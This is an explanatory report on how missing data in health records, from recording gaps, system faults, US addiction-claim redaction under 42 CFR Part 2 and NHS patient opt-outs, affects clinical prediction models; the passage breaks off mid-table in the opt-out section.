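# Missing data in healthcare AI: privacy rules, system faults, recording gaps and the reliability of predictions

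## How gaps arise in patient records and reach a prediction model

Missing data in healthcare are values that a researcher or a computer program looks for in a patient's record and does not find. The record is usually an electronic health record (EHR), a hospital or practice's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. Doctors and nurses write in it to treat patients and to bill for the treatment. Prediction software now uses the same files. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their EHR, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office. A doctor who notices a gap can ask the patient or repeat the test, but the software has to calculate a prediction despite the gap.

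### From stored records to live predictions

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as having a disease, developing one, dying or returning to hospital. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls the predicted outcome the "event". The inputs are items from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, heart rate and laboratory results. Older models are formulas that multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. Many newer models are collections of small decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and the trees' results add up to a score.

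Analysts develop a model on stored records of past patients, which include whether each patient had the event. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, or the splits in its decision trees, to make the predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. In deployment, the model runs on current patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a typical case. Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs, and the EHR software company Epic supplies a tree-based model to detect it early. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from the first five months of 2023. In 2024 the model gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on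 whatever data their record held at that time. The researchers hid the scores from clinicians and checked them against what happened to the patients.

### How a lactate result goes missing

Blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is one of the values that matters in sepsis. For a lactate result to reach a model, a clinician orders the test, a nurse draws blood, the laboratory measures the lactate, the laboratory's software sends the number to the EHR, and another program copies it into the field that feeds the model. Any of these steps can fail because of human recording, system faults or privacy rules.

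A value is often missing because nobody ordered the test. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give the example of a clinician who does not measure lactate because they expect it to be normal. In other cases, the laboratory runs the test but a technician forgets to enter the result. Both are human recording gaps. Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, also describe patients who do not disclose a sensitive condition and tired staff who skip fields on a confusing screen.

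System faults can keep existing results from reaching the model. A message between two programs fails, or the laboratory renames a test and the program that feeds the model still searches for the old name. A model that runs at a fixed moment also misses any result that arrives later. *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction* (2025) covers 30,421 emergency patients with heart complaints. At the moment of prediction, six of nine laboratory values were missing for more than 90% of them. Creatinine, a kidney test, was missing for 60.2%, but for only 10.4% of patients with at least two electrocardiograms, who had waited longer by then. Much of this is due to normal laboratory processing time rather than faults, and doctors may also have ordered more tests for the patients they kept longer.

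An extraction program can also hide gaps by filling them in. The auditors in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* checked extracted data against the live EHR and could not find 31% of the vital signs. The program was written as if every visit included vital signs, so for visits without any, such as physical therapy, it had copied in values from other visits, which made those fields look complete.

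The lactate result may instead be in another hospital's records. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (2026) compared the University of Florida health system's records for patients with type 2 diabetes with their claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The health system's records held 38.3% of the encounters that appeared in the claims. The cause of such a gap is a system fault if incompatible software keeps the other encounters out, or a privacy rule if a law or the patient's refusal does.

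Privacy rules also remove values from data that a hospital already holds, usually before the hospital shares the data with researchers. *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis* (Farsani, Htway and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 hospitals without patient or hospital identifiers. Lactate results were unavailable for 32.9% of the sepsis stays in 2018 and 50.4% in 2025. Doctors may have tested less, or some hospitals may have stopped sending results, but the researchers could not tell which without hospital identifiers.

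The cause of a gap affects whose data go missing. A hospital-wide connection failure loses the results of both sick and healthy patients. An unordered test reflects a judgement about one patient, and a rule that withholds one kind of diagnosis affects only the people who have it.

### How incomplete routine records are

Key clinical variables are often missing 15–30% of the time, according to Gurupur and colleagues, and in some settings 30–40% of variables lack more than half of their expected values. These averages are a poor guide to any one field because rates vary widely. Age and sex are nearly always present. In the Florida data, body mass index (BMI) was available for 82.4% of the patients, but the records showed a long-term blood sugar test for only 53.6% of the patients who had one according to Medicare. In the audit of extracted data, routine metabolic tests were missing for 21%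 of patients and rarer inflammation tests for more than 95%.

Intensive care records have fewer gaps because staff measure constantly, but some data are still missing. Digitale and colleagues studied children on ventilators in San Francisco and found 18.2% of the data missing after pooling measurements into four-hour windows. Shorter windows would have left more blanks, so such percentages depend partly on the window length the analyst chooses.

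General practices take measurements far less often. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) reports that 68% of patients in Australia and 55% in Canada had no BMI recorded in the year before the study began. One plausible reason is that clinicians do not update the BMI of people whose weight seems healthy, as *Bridging the gap* (2025) suggests.

These rates also change over time. *Evolution of Computerized Provider Order Entry Documentation* (2026) reports that at a Riyadh hospital, missing weights fell from 74% in 2015 to 7% in 2019, and missing allergy entries fell from 85% to 27%. This is good for patients, but for a model developed on the 2015 records it would be a missingness shift, meaning a change between development and deployment in the process that determines which values are missing.

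### What a model does with a blank

Analysts have three basic options. They can drop every patient with a gap, which Digitale and colleagues describe as the most common approach in published prediction models. They can fill the gap with an estimate (imputation), such as the average of the recorded values or the patient's own last result. Or they can use the blank itself as information, either by adding an input that marks the value as absent (a missing indicator) or by using decision trees that accept blanks. In such a tree, the algorithm sends patients with a blank down whichever branch best fits the outcomes in the development data.

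The Massachusetts sepsis model combines two of these approaches. When the oxygen delivery field was empty, the software entered "room air", on the reasonable assumption that nobody records the absence of an oxygen mask. It left all other blanks unfilled, and the model's decision trees handled them as missing values.

Farsani and colleagues handled missing lactate values in two ways, and the estimated trend in readmissions depended on which they used. When they treated "not available" as a third category alongside "normal" and "abnormal", they kept all 95,655 hospitalisations, and the odds of readmission with sepsis appeared to rise by about 2% per calendar year. When they dropped the stays without a lactate, 52,014 remained, and the trend was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Missing lactates were also not equivalent to normal ones. After adjustment for other differences between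 patients, the odds of readmission were 12% higher with a missing lactate than with a normal one, and 18% higher with an abnormal one. Such missingness is called informative because the absence of a value helps to predict the outcome.

Developers can exclude patients with missing data only while building a model. In clinical use, a hospital patient needs a score immediately, and a model that requires complete inputs cannot produce one when data are missing.

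### Three missingness mechanisms

How far an analyst can trust a filled-in value depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that determines which values are absent. Statisticians classify these mechanisms using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Let X stand for all of a patient's values, split into a recorded part O and an unrecorded part U, and let M mark which values are absent. P(M | X) is then the probability of a pattern of gaps, given all of the patient's values. The examples come from Digitale and colleagues.

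- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M | X) = P(M). The gaps have nothing to do with the patient. A technician forgets to enter a result, and it could have been anyone's.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(M | X) = P(M | O). The gaps depend only on recorded values. Staff omit height more often for patients of a certain weight and sex, and the record holds both weight and sex.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(M | X) still depends on U once O is taken into account. A clinician orders no lactate because they expect a normal result, so low values go missing more often than high ones.

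The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because MAR gaps can follow a strict pattern as long as it depends only on recorded values. The label applies to a set of variables rather than to a single field, and *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions. If a clinician decided against a lactate test based only on blood pressure and temperature, and the data include both, the gap is MAR. If the decision depended on the patient's colour and manner, and nobody recorded them, the gap is missing not at random (MNAR).

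Recorded data alone usually cannot show which of the two is true. Suppose 100 patients have infections and the record shows 20 high lactates, 30 normal ones and 50 blanks. This record could arise in at least two ways. Doctors may have tested half of the patients regardless of their lactate, in which case 20 of the untested patients would have high lactate and 30 would have normal lactate. Or doctors may have been good at spotting who did not need the test, and tested 80% of the patients with high lactate and 40% of the others. Then 5 of the untested patients would have high lactate and 45 would have normal lactate.

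Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is general. The probability of everything, seen and unseen, splits into two factors:

P(O, M, U) = P(O, M) × P(U | O, M)

The data bear only on P(O, M), the recorded values and the pattern of gaps. The other factor, P(U | O, M), describes the unrecorded values. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so it drops out of any measure of how well a model fits the data. An analyst can therefore take any MNAR model, replace P(U | O, M) with P(U | O), and obtain a MAR model that fits equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values, which the recorded data cannot check. Gurupur and colleagues suggest comparing distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect gaps that are not random. This test can give evidence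 against MCAR, but it cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR unless the analyst adds assumptions or finds the missing values, for example in the paper chart.

Wrong guesses about missing values can cause errors that are hard to see in averages. In the textbook chapter *Nonignorable missing data*, Stef van Buuren imagines a population with a mean systolic blood pressure of 150 mmHg, in which staff record 65% of readings at 100 mmHg and all readings at 200. About 12% of readings are missing. The recorded readings average 151.6, close to the true mean, but the missing ones average 138.6. Filling the gaps with the recorded average would therefore make those patients' readings 13 mmHg too high on average. A survey of the whole population could tolerate this error, but a prediction model produces a number for each patient and would use the wrong readings as inputs.

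Analysts can still argue for or against MAR (missing at random) from how the gaps arose. Mathur and colleagues check MAR using a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which. When only lactate has gaps, the check requires that no open path connect the lactate level with whether anyone recorded it, once the analyst accounts for the other variables in the data. How ill the patient looks creates such a path, because illness raises lactate and also prompts the test. Recording more about the patient can close the path. But adding variables does not always help. In a Swedish health survey, the same researchers concluded that income did not belong in the analysis, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

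### AUROC and calibration

Researchers mostly judge prediction models by AUROC and calibration, and gaps in the data can worsen one without affecting the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event.

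In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, a model predicts a 10% risk of an event for 100 patients and a 40% risk for the other 100. The event occurs in 10 patients in the first group and 40 in the second, so the model is calibrated. The AUROC compares each of the 50 patients who had the event with each of the 150 who did not, which makes 7,500 pairs. The patient who had the event has the higher predicted risk in 3,600 pairs, and the two patients have the same predicted risk in 3,300, which count half. The AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

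Halving every prediction, to 5% and 20%, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the model then predicts 25 events where 50 occur. A ward that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would have treated 100 patients using the original predictions and now treats none. Conversely, a model that gives all 200 patients a risk of 25%, the true overall rate, is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

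Real models with similar AUROCs can also differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which an earlier study had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011, which is well calibrated, selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

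A score of 60 from the Massachusetts sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk, though the model reached an AUROC of 0.89 by one common definition of sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test. That restriction probably also changed the mix of patients, so the missing test may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that 0.89 overstates how well the model performs before a lactate order, when a warning would be most useful.

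### Missing inputs, missing outcomes and missing patients

A missing outcome is harder to notice than a missing input, which a program can detect as a blank, because the record of a patient who died elsewhere looks like the record of one who survived. The Florida health system's records held only 68.2% of the deaths that appeared in the Medicare data. In such records, a group with a true death risk of 10% appears to have a risk of about 7%, and a model trained on them reproduces that figure. If the unrecorded deaths are spread evenly over all patients, the model's ranking of patients by risk stays the same and the AUROC barely changes, but every predicted risk is about a third too low. Testing the model on other records from the same system would not expose the error, because deaths are missing there too. Farsani and colleagues warn of this problem in their own data, where 6.37% of stays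 led to a readmission with sepsis but readmissions outside the participating hospitals may not have been counted.

Patients who are missing from a data set entirely leave no blank fields in it. Rose (2023), in *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI*, points out that even the largest clinical data sets cover a small fraction of the population, and mainly the communities with the best access to care. Analysts can also remove patients by dropping incomplete records. In the sepsis data, dropping the 43,641 stays without a lactate value also discarded their recorded age, discharge destination and readmission status. An AUROC calculated on the remaining 52,014 stays does not measure how a model would perform on the patients left out.

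## Addiction claims withheld from US research data, 2013–2017

Between 2013 and 2017, the US government removed about 5% of hospital claims from the Medicare data it gave to researchers. A claim is the bill that a hospital or doctor sends to an insurer, with codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. To comply with a privacy rule, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, deleted every claim in the research files that contained a code for drug or alcohol problems. The deletions left no blank fields, so anyone who trained a model on the files would have seen fewer hospital stays for some patients and no sign that any were missing.

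### The privacy rule behind the deletions

The rule, 42 CFR Part 2 (Part 2), is a federal regulation on the confidentiality of addiction treatment records. It dates from 1975, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) writes and interprets it. Patients whose records are disclosed can lose their jobs, their homes or custody of their children, and some face arrest (SAMHSA, 2017). Part 2 is meant to ensure that people who seek treatment are no more exposed to these harms than people who do not. It requires federally assisted programmes that offer addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral to get a patient's consent before sharing records, with some exceptions.

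For decades the rule had no effect on CMS research data. CMS explained the change to the health economist Austin Frakt, who published its reasons in *CMS's statement about data withholding*. CMS had seen no need to remove anything from the research files because they had never contained names, addresses or social security numbers. Then researchers began to ask for identifiable data that they could link to other sources, and the growing number of outside databases made it easier to identify patients. In 2013 SAMHSA advised CMS not to release research files with addiction treatment information unless patients consented. CMS said that files without identifiable information were still complete, but Frakt's colleagues told him they could not get addiction claims even in de-identified form.

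Few researchers knew about the change, and none of the senior investigators Frakt spoke to had known about the deletions when they received their data. A national file with no alcohol diagnoses is obviously incomplete, but someone studying heart failure has little reason to look for them. Frakt first described the change as something he had heard from trusted sources, in *Disclosing drug and alcohol related data*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. He then reported in *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?* that an anonymous analyst had searched complete Medicare files from 2011 for the codes on CMS's list and found them on about 5% of inpatient claims, 1% of claims from outpatient institutions and 0.5% of claims from doctors. The same search found almost none in the 2012 files.

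### The dispute over the research exception

Part 2 has an exception for research, and lawyers disagreed about whether CMS could use it. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration is Wrong About Data Disclosure*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that CMS could. Section 2.52 allows disclosure of patient identifying information for scientific research, and the regulation defines that information to include names and social security numbers. Researchers had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, follow a security plan and have outside reviewers approve it.

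Bagley also noted that in the 1970s, officials had considered requiring consent for every study and decided against it. They wrote that such a requirement could stop investigators from tracing an unknown plague because no one had signed a form before falling ill. Bagley argued that if SAMHSA now wanted a stricter rule, the law required it to propose one and let the public comment.

The government replied, in an answer published on The Incidental Economist, that section 2.52 left it to the director of a treatment programme to decide whether a study met the conditions for disclosure. CMS pays for treatment but does not provide it, so it had no programme director and could not use the exception. A week after the first article, Bagley wrote there that he was "not so sure" SAMHSA had misread its rules, although its decision-making still troubled him. The statute behind the regulation also allows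 disclosure to qualified researchers, so the obstacle was the wording of the regulation, which SAMHSA could change without new legislation.

SAMHSA changed the rule on releasing addiction treatment records for research in 2017. Any lawful holder of the records, including an insurer, may now release them for research that meets federal standards for protecting human subjects. Researchers may publish only aggregate results and may not pass identifiable records on to others. According to The Incidental Economist, the Trump administration put the change on hold when it took office, and the change took effect on 21 March 2017.

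CMS then began to restore the missing claims, but researchers who already held redacted files had to obtain new ones. In *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years, Fueling Flawed Research*, Murtha (2018) describes going back to the restored data as costly and difficult. Some studies continued to use old data. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Long-term Concurrent Use of Stimulants and Opioids*, for example, used Medicaid files that ended in 2010 while its researchers waited for CMS to approve access to data up to 2013.

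### Why other diagnoses vanished too

CMS removed any claim that included a substance-use code from its research files (Medical Xpress, *Examination of effect of CMS policy to suppress substance abuse claims data*, 2016). Suppose a man was hospitalized with cirrhosis, and his claim also listed hepatitis C, depression and alcohol dependence. Because of the alcohol dependence code, the entire claim was removed, including the other three diagnoses and the record of his hospital stay.

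The structure of the data partly explains this. A claim consists of lines, one for each service. In *Creation of the 2023 Benefit Year Enrollee-Level EDGE Limited Data Sets* (2025), a memo about a more recent research file, CMS notes that every line of a claim carries the same diagnosis codes. Removing each line with a listed diagnosis therefore removes the whole claim. Procedure codes belong to single lines, but CMS also deletes the whole claim if any line has a listed procedure code.

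CMS could have used a narrower filter. The Incidental Economist obtained a workbook from a CMS contractor that distinguished claims with addiction as the main diagnosis from claims that listed it anywhere. CMS used the broader criterion, so it also removed stays for other illnesses in which a doctor had noted a drinking problem. Because the filter used only codes, it could also remove claims from ordinary hospital wards that Part 2 did not cover.

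In 2017 SAMHSA clarified that the ban on passing on records covers only information that would identify someone as having a substance use disorder. A diagnosis of hepatitis C or depression does not do this. CMS could have deleted the addiction codes and kept the rest of the claim, although the remaining procedures might sometimes have revealed the addiction diagnosis.

### Two measurements of the damage

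In a 2016 JAMA paper, Kathryn Rough of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and colleagues measured the effect of withholding addiction claims. They compared Medicaid data for 2000–2006, which included these claims, with data for 2007–2010, which did not. For each year they calculated how often claims listed six conditions common among people with addictions: hepatitis C, HIV, cirrhosis, tobacco use, depression and anxiety. They did the same for four conditions with no strong link to addiction: type 2 diabetes, stroke, high blood pressure and kidney disease.

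Inpatient diagnosis rates for the first six conditions fell suddenly when the redacted data began, with reported falls of 57% for hepatitis C, 49% for cirrhosis and 38% for depression. In outpatient data, only the 6.3% fall in anxiety was statistically significant, according to The Hospitalist. Rates for the four comparison conditions hardly changed. A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes, but a general change in coding or in who had Medicaid would probably have affected diabetes and stroke too.

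The dates look inconsistent because CMS said it received SAMHSA's advice in 2013. Patients probably received the care in 2007–2010, and CMS released the redacted files for those years later. The study of stimulants and opioids obtained most of its 1999–2010 Medicaid files before the redaction began, so two research groups could have held different versions of the same year's data.

Austin, Bynum and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Term Implications Of A Short-Term Policy*, measured the effect more directly by applying the redaction themselves to complete Medicare claims from 2012 and comparing the results. Redaction lowered the measured prevalence of hepatitis C by 11.7%, and the error was larger among people under 65, who mostly qualify for Medicare through a disability. Of the beneficiaries with inpatient claims, 7.1% lost at least one claim. Murtha reports that the redacted data understated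 inpatient spending by $6.8 billion, or about 5%, and admissions also by about 5%, which matches the count in Frakt's post.

The two hepatitis C figures, 57% and 11.7%, differ mainly because Rough and colleagues measured how often the diagnosis appeared in hospital data, while Austin and colleagues measured how many people appeared to have the disease. Suppose ten patients with hepatitis C each have one hospital claim and one clinic claim that list it. Six of the hospital claims also contain a substance-use code, and one of those six patients has such a code on the clinic claim too. Redaction cuts the number of hospital diagnoses from ten to four, a fall of 60%. But nine of the ten patients still have at least one claim that lists hepatitis C, so the number of known patients falls by only 10%.

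The populations also differed. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, while most Medicare patients are over 65, an age at which substance use is less common. The study designs also contributed to the gap. Austin and colleagues compared the same claims with and without redaction, so no other change over time could affect their result. The published figures do not show how much of the gap each difference explains.

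How deleted claims affect a prediction model depends on the variable. A long-term diagnosis may appear on many claims, so it can remain in the data if CMS deletes one, but a readmission appears on a single hospital claim and disappears if CMS deletes that claim.

### The effect on a readmission model

In a hypothetical data set of 1,000 hospital discharges, 200 patients return within 30 days. Doctors record a substance-use code in 40 of the return stays and in none of the original stays. Redaction removes those 40 return stays, so the patients appear not to have been readmitted, and the measured readmission rate falls from 20% to 16%.

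A model trained on these claims predicts an average readmission risk of 16%. For the next 1,000 similar patients, it predicts 160 readmissions, but 200 occur. Because the model is calibrated to the false rate, tests on other redacted claims would not reveal the error, as with the unrecorded deaths in Florida.

The model's ranking would suffer too, because in practice the deletions would be concentrated among certain patients. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have liver disease, and they account for 30 of the 40 deleted readmissions:

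| Patients | Discharges | True readmissions | Deleted | Readmissions left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With liver disease | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 | 30 (15%) |
| Without liver disease | 800 | 140 (17.5%) | 10 | 130 (16.25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 40 | 160 (16%) |

A model that uses only liver disease as an input would now rate these patients as slightly safer than the others, although their true risk is much higher. Its AUROC against the true outcomes would be 0.44, which is worse than guessing, while the correct ranking would give 0.56. A hospital that used the model to choose patients for follow-up calls would call the lower-risk patients first.

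In real data, many of the original stays would also have a substance-use code, and CMS would delete those discharges. The model would then have few or no such patients to learn from but would still have to score them in deployment. These patients tend to be at higher risk. HealthDay's *Substance use disorder linked to higher risk for unplanned readmissions* (2025) describes a study of 22,108 adult inpatients in which the adjusted risk of an unplanned return within 30 days was 24% higher for people with any substance use disorder and 40% higher for those with opioid use disorder.

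Redaction also removes data from the model's inputs. Some patients with depression or hepatitis C appear in the training data without the diagnosis, so the model learns too weak a link between the diagnosis and the outcome. The hospital that uses the model has those diagnoses in its own unredacted records. The privacy rule therefore causes a missingness shift, in which values missing during development are available in deployment.

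The usual methods for filling gaps offer little help. Whether a claim is missing depends on a code within that claim, which the researcher cannot see, so the data are missing not at random. Because whole claims are missing, the file also has no blank fields for imputation to fill. A researcher who knows the policy can at least check whether the expected codes are present, or compare the totals with an older, complete file.

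No published study appears to have trained a prediction model on redacted claims and tested it on complete ones, so the direction of the errors is clearer than their size. Researchers could run such a test fairly simply with the method of Austin and colleagues, by training one model on complete claims and another on the same claims after redaction, then comparing both models' predictions with the true outcomes.

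### Redaction since 2017

The 2017 amendment restored access for qualifying researchers, but CMS still removes addiction claims from data it supplies to others. One example is the research file described in the 2025 memo, which covers people with individual and small-group insurance. Applicants who do not show that they meet the research conditions in Part 2 receive a redacted version with 749.7 million lines of medical claims instead of 769.1 million, a loss of 2.5%. The redaction also removes every medical claim of 91,633 people, who remain in the enrolment file and so look like people who did not see a doctor all year.

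CMS leaves prescriptions in that file, including those for addiction drugs, because doctors also prescribe these drugs for other conditions. Some patients' records may therefore include prescriptions but no medical visit that explains them. A developer who noticed this pattern could suspect redaction but could not recover the diagnoses.

Redaction also affects data for current patients. CMS sends claims to accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. NAACOS (2020), which represents these organisations, complained in a letter that the claims lacked addiction data. On 23 April 2026, the team behind BCDA, one of the CMS data feeds, added 42 codes to the list it uses to withhold claims (*Additional Substance Abuse Diagnosis Codes Suppressed*, 2026). The feed now leaves out any claim with one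 of these codes, even a claim for a yearly check-up where a doctor noted the diagnosis in passing.

CMS advised that claims from before the change could stay as they were. Patients with one of the new codes may therefore have a check-up on file for 2025 and none for late 2026, although their care did not change. A model that treats missed check-ups as a warning sign would overestimate the risk for some of these patients, and one that treats few visits as a sign of good health would underestimate it.

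Part 2 has become less strict about sharing records for care. In the CARES Act of 2020, Congress brought it closer to HIPAA, the general US law on health privacy, and the government amended the regulation in February 2024. Addiction treatment providers had to comply fully by 16 February 2026, according to CareOregon's *New regulations for substance use disorder records* (2025). They must now tell patients about data breaches, and violations can bring civil or criminal penalties. To share records, they use a consent form that covers treatment, payment and healthcare operations, according to *Prepare Now*, a notice from the insurer Premera. Investigators still cannot use the records to prosecute a patient without the patient's written consent or a court order, according to *Changes to 42 CFR Part 2*.

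Some organisations are allowed to hold addiction records only if they keep them separate from other records. CIVHC, the nonprofit that runs Colorado's database of insurance claims, began collecting addiction claims after the CARES Act on condition that it separated them from the rest of the database, according to its *Substance Use Disorder (SUD) Claim Collection FAQ*. The training data for a model built on the main database would not include these claims.

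States have passed similar laws for other kinds of care. A 2023 California law, AB 352, requires companies that store medical records electronically to be able to separate information on abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care from the rest of a patient's record. They must also be able to block access to it from other states, some of which prosecute abortion providers. If a Californian falls ill in another state, the hospital there may receive a record without those entries, and its software would have no way to detect that the record is incomplete.

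### Privacy law as a source of bias

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Problematic Interactions Between AI and Health Privacy* (2021) that health privacy law can bias medical AI. The law makes data hard to collect and share, so a few organisations hold most of the data developers can use, and their patients may differ from everyone else. Requiring consent can also bias the data if the people who agree differ from those who refuse. Price also argues that the law protects patients less than it seems to, because AI can infer health information from data the law does not cover. The addiction claims are a more direct example of bias, because CMS chose which records to withhold by diagnosis.

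Weaker privacy rules could create other gaps. People who fear losing a job or custody of a child may avoid treatment or hide their drug use from a doctor, and then no one records the diagnosis. This would harm the patients first, and also leave research files and hospital records incomplete. The extent of the problem is hard to measure because people who avoid treatment leave no treatment records to count.

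Some members of the public raised this kind of concern about the 2017 amendment. One told SAMHSA that most organisations holding the records could not tell whether a research request was genuine, and that sharing with researchers would undo protections patients had relied on for 40 years. SAMHSA replied that ethics boards already review such studies. It also cited the study by Rough and colleagues, which many researchers had mentioned in their comments, and agreed that withholding the data was hindering public health research during the opioid epidemic.

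SAMHSA chose to control how researchers use the records instead of removing them from the data. This preserves the information a model needs and keeps the ban on using the records against patients. Patients must still trust researchers to keep the data safe, and some patients may not.

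## Patient opt-outs in England and the Foresight model

Patients in England can opt out of having their records used for research, and on 31 May 2026, 5.62% of them, about one in 18, had a national opt-out. Opting out does not affect a patient's own care, so a hospital that adopts a model built on research data will also use it on patients whose records the developers never saw. In the US, the government used diagnoses to decide which addiction claims to withhold, so researchers could repeat the deletions and measure their effect. Researchers cannot reproduce England's opt-outs in the same way, because patients opt out for private reasons and researchers do not know how they differ from other patients.

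### The two opt-outs

The National Health Service (NHS) gives patients two ways to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. The national data opt-out applies across most NHS organisations, and patients can register it in the NHS App. NHS England, which runs the health service, stores the choice with the patient's NHS number, and the choice stays in force after the patient dies, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. The type 1 opt-out, also called the GP data opt-out, stops a general practice from sharing confidential information for research and planning. Patients register it at the practice, and it covers only the data held there, according to NHS Kent and Medway. Someone with only a type 1 opt-out can therefore still have hospital records in a research dataset.

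Many people have only one of the two opt-outs. In March 2025, 3.46 million patients (5.6%) had a national opt-out and 2.0 million (3.3%) had a type 1 opt-out, according to *Opt out rates over time*, a briefing by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential.

The national opt-out also does not apply where there is a legal requirement, a court order or an overriding public interest, as NHS England told participants in a public consultation. In 2020 NHS England built a national dataset of GP records for COVID-19 research, which respected type 1 opt-outs but not national ones. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a long-established research database of GP records, leaves out people who have opted out. The same patient can therefore appear in one dataset but not another.

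### The rises of 2021 and 2026

In May 2021 the government announced a central database of GP records, with codes in place of names. Campaigners thought the plan was not transparent enough and urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used published NHS counts to measure the response. Between the end of May and the end of June, 1.34 million people registered a national opt-out, and the share of GP-registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%.

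By then the opt-out rate was 5.53% among females and 4.41% among males. It was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37%, and lowest among children under ten, at 1.38%. Local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation, but they measured deprivation by the practice's postcode, so they could not tell whether poorer individuals opt out more.

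Type 1 opt-outs rose much less, from 2.59% to 3.3%, although they control which data leaves a GP surgery. medConfidential blames NHS England for publicising only the national opt-out.

The national rate then barely moved, from 5.39% in November 2021 to 5.40% in January 2024. In August 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. He attributed the rise to increased media interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported that Frith was also worried that mistrust of Palantir, the US company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform, was making people less willing to share data.

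The 60,000 opt-outs are about 0.1% of the population, far fewer than in 2021. Palantir may not be the only cause. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) found that articles on consent and opt-outs tripled between mid-April and June, a period that also followed a data breach at UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers.

People who opt out because of Palantir may not keep their data off its platform. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient data, stated that the NHS was using the platform only to support care, so the national opt-out did not apply to it. In July the Guardian removed that passage from the statement. If the passage was correct, opting out withdrew these patients' data from research but not from the platform.

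### When opt-outs bias a model

Even random opt-outs make a dataset smaller. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults that looks for an increase in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's data, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

Bias can arise when people with certain illnesses opt out more often than others. Suppose researchers want to know whether anxiety is linked to a cancer. They calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of cancer among people with anxiety divided by the odds among people without it. A value of 1 means no link. Let s be the share of a group that stays in the data. The first digit after it shows whether the group has anxiety (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the second shows whether it has cancer. Then:

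observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

The formula follows from how researchers calculate an odds ratio. They multiply the number of people with both conditions by the number with neither, then divide by the product of the other two groups' sizes. Opt-outs shrink each of these four numbers by its own s.

Tazare and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of people have anxiety and 1% have the cancer, with no link between them. The table applies the formula to a million such people, with invented staying rates:

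| Group | People | Share who stay | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and cancer | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Anxiety only | 99,000 | 0.90 | 89,100 |
| Cancer only | 9,000 | 0.90 | 8,100 |
| Neither | 891,000 | 0.95 | 846,450 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.944 | 944,350 |

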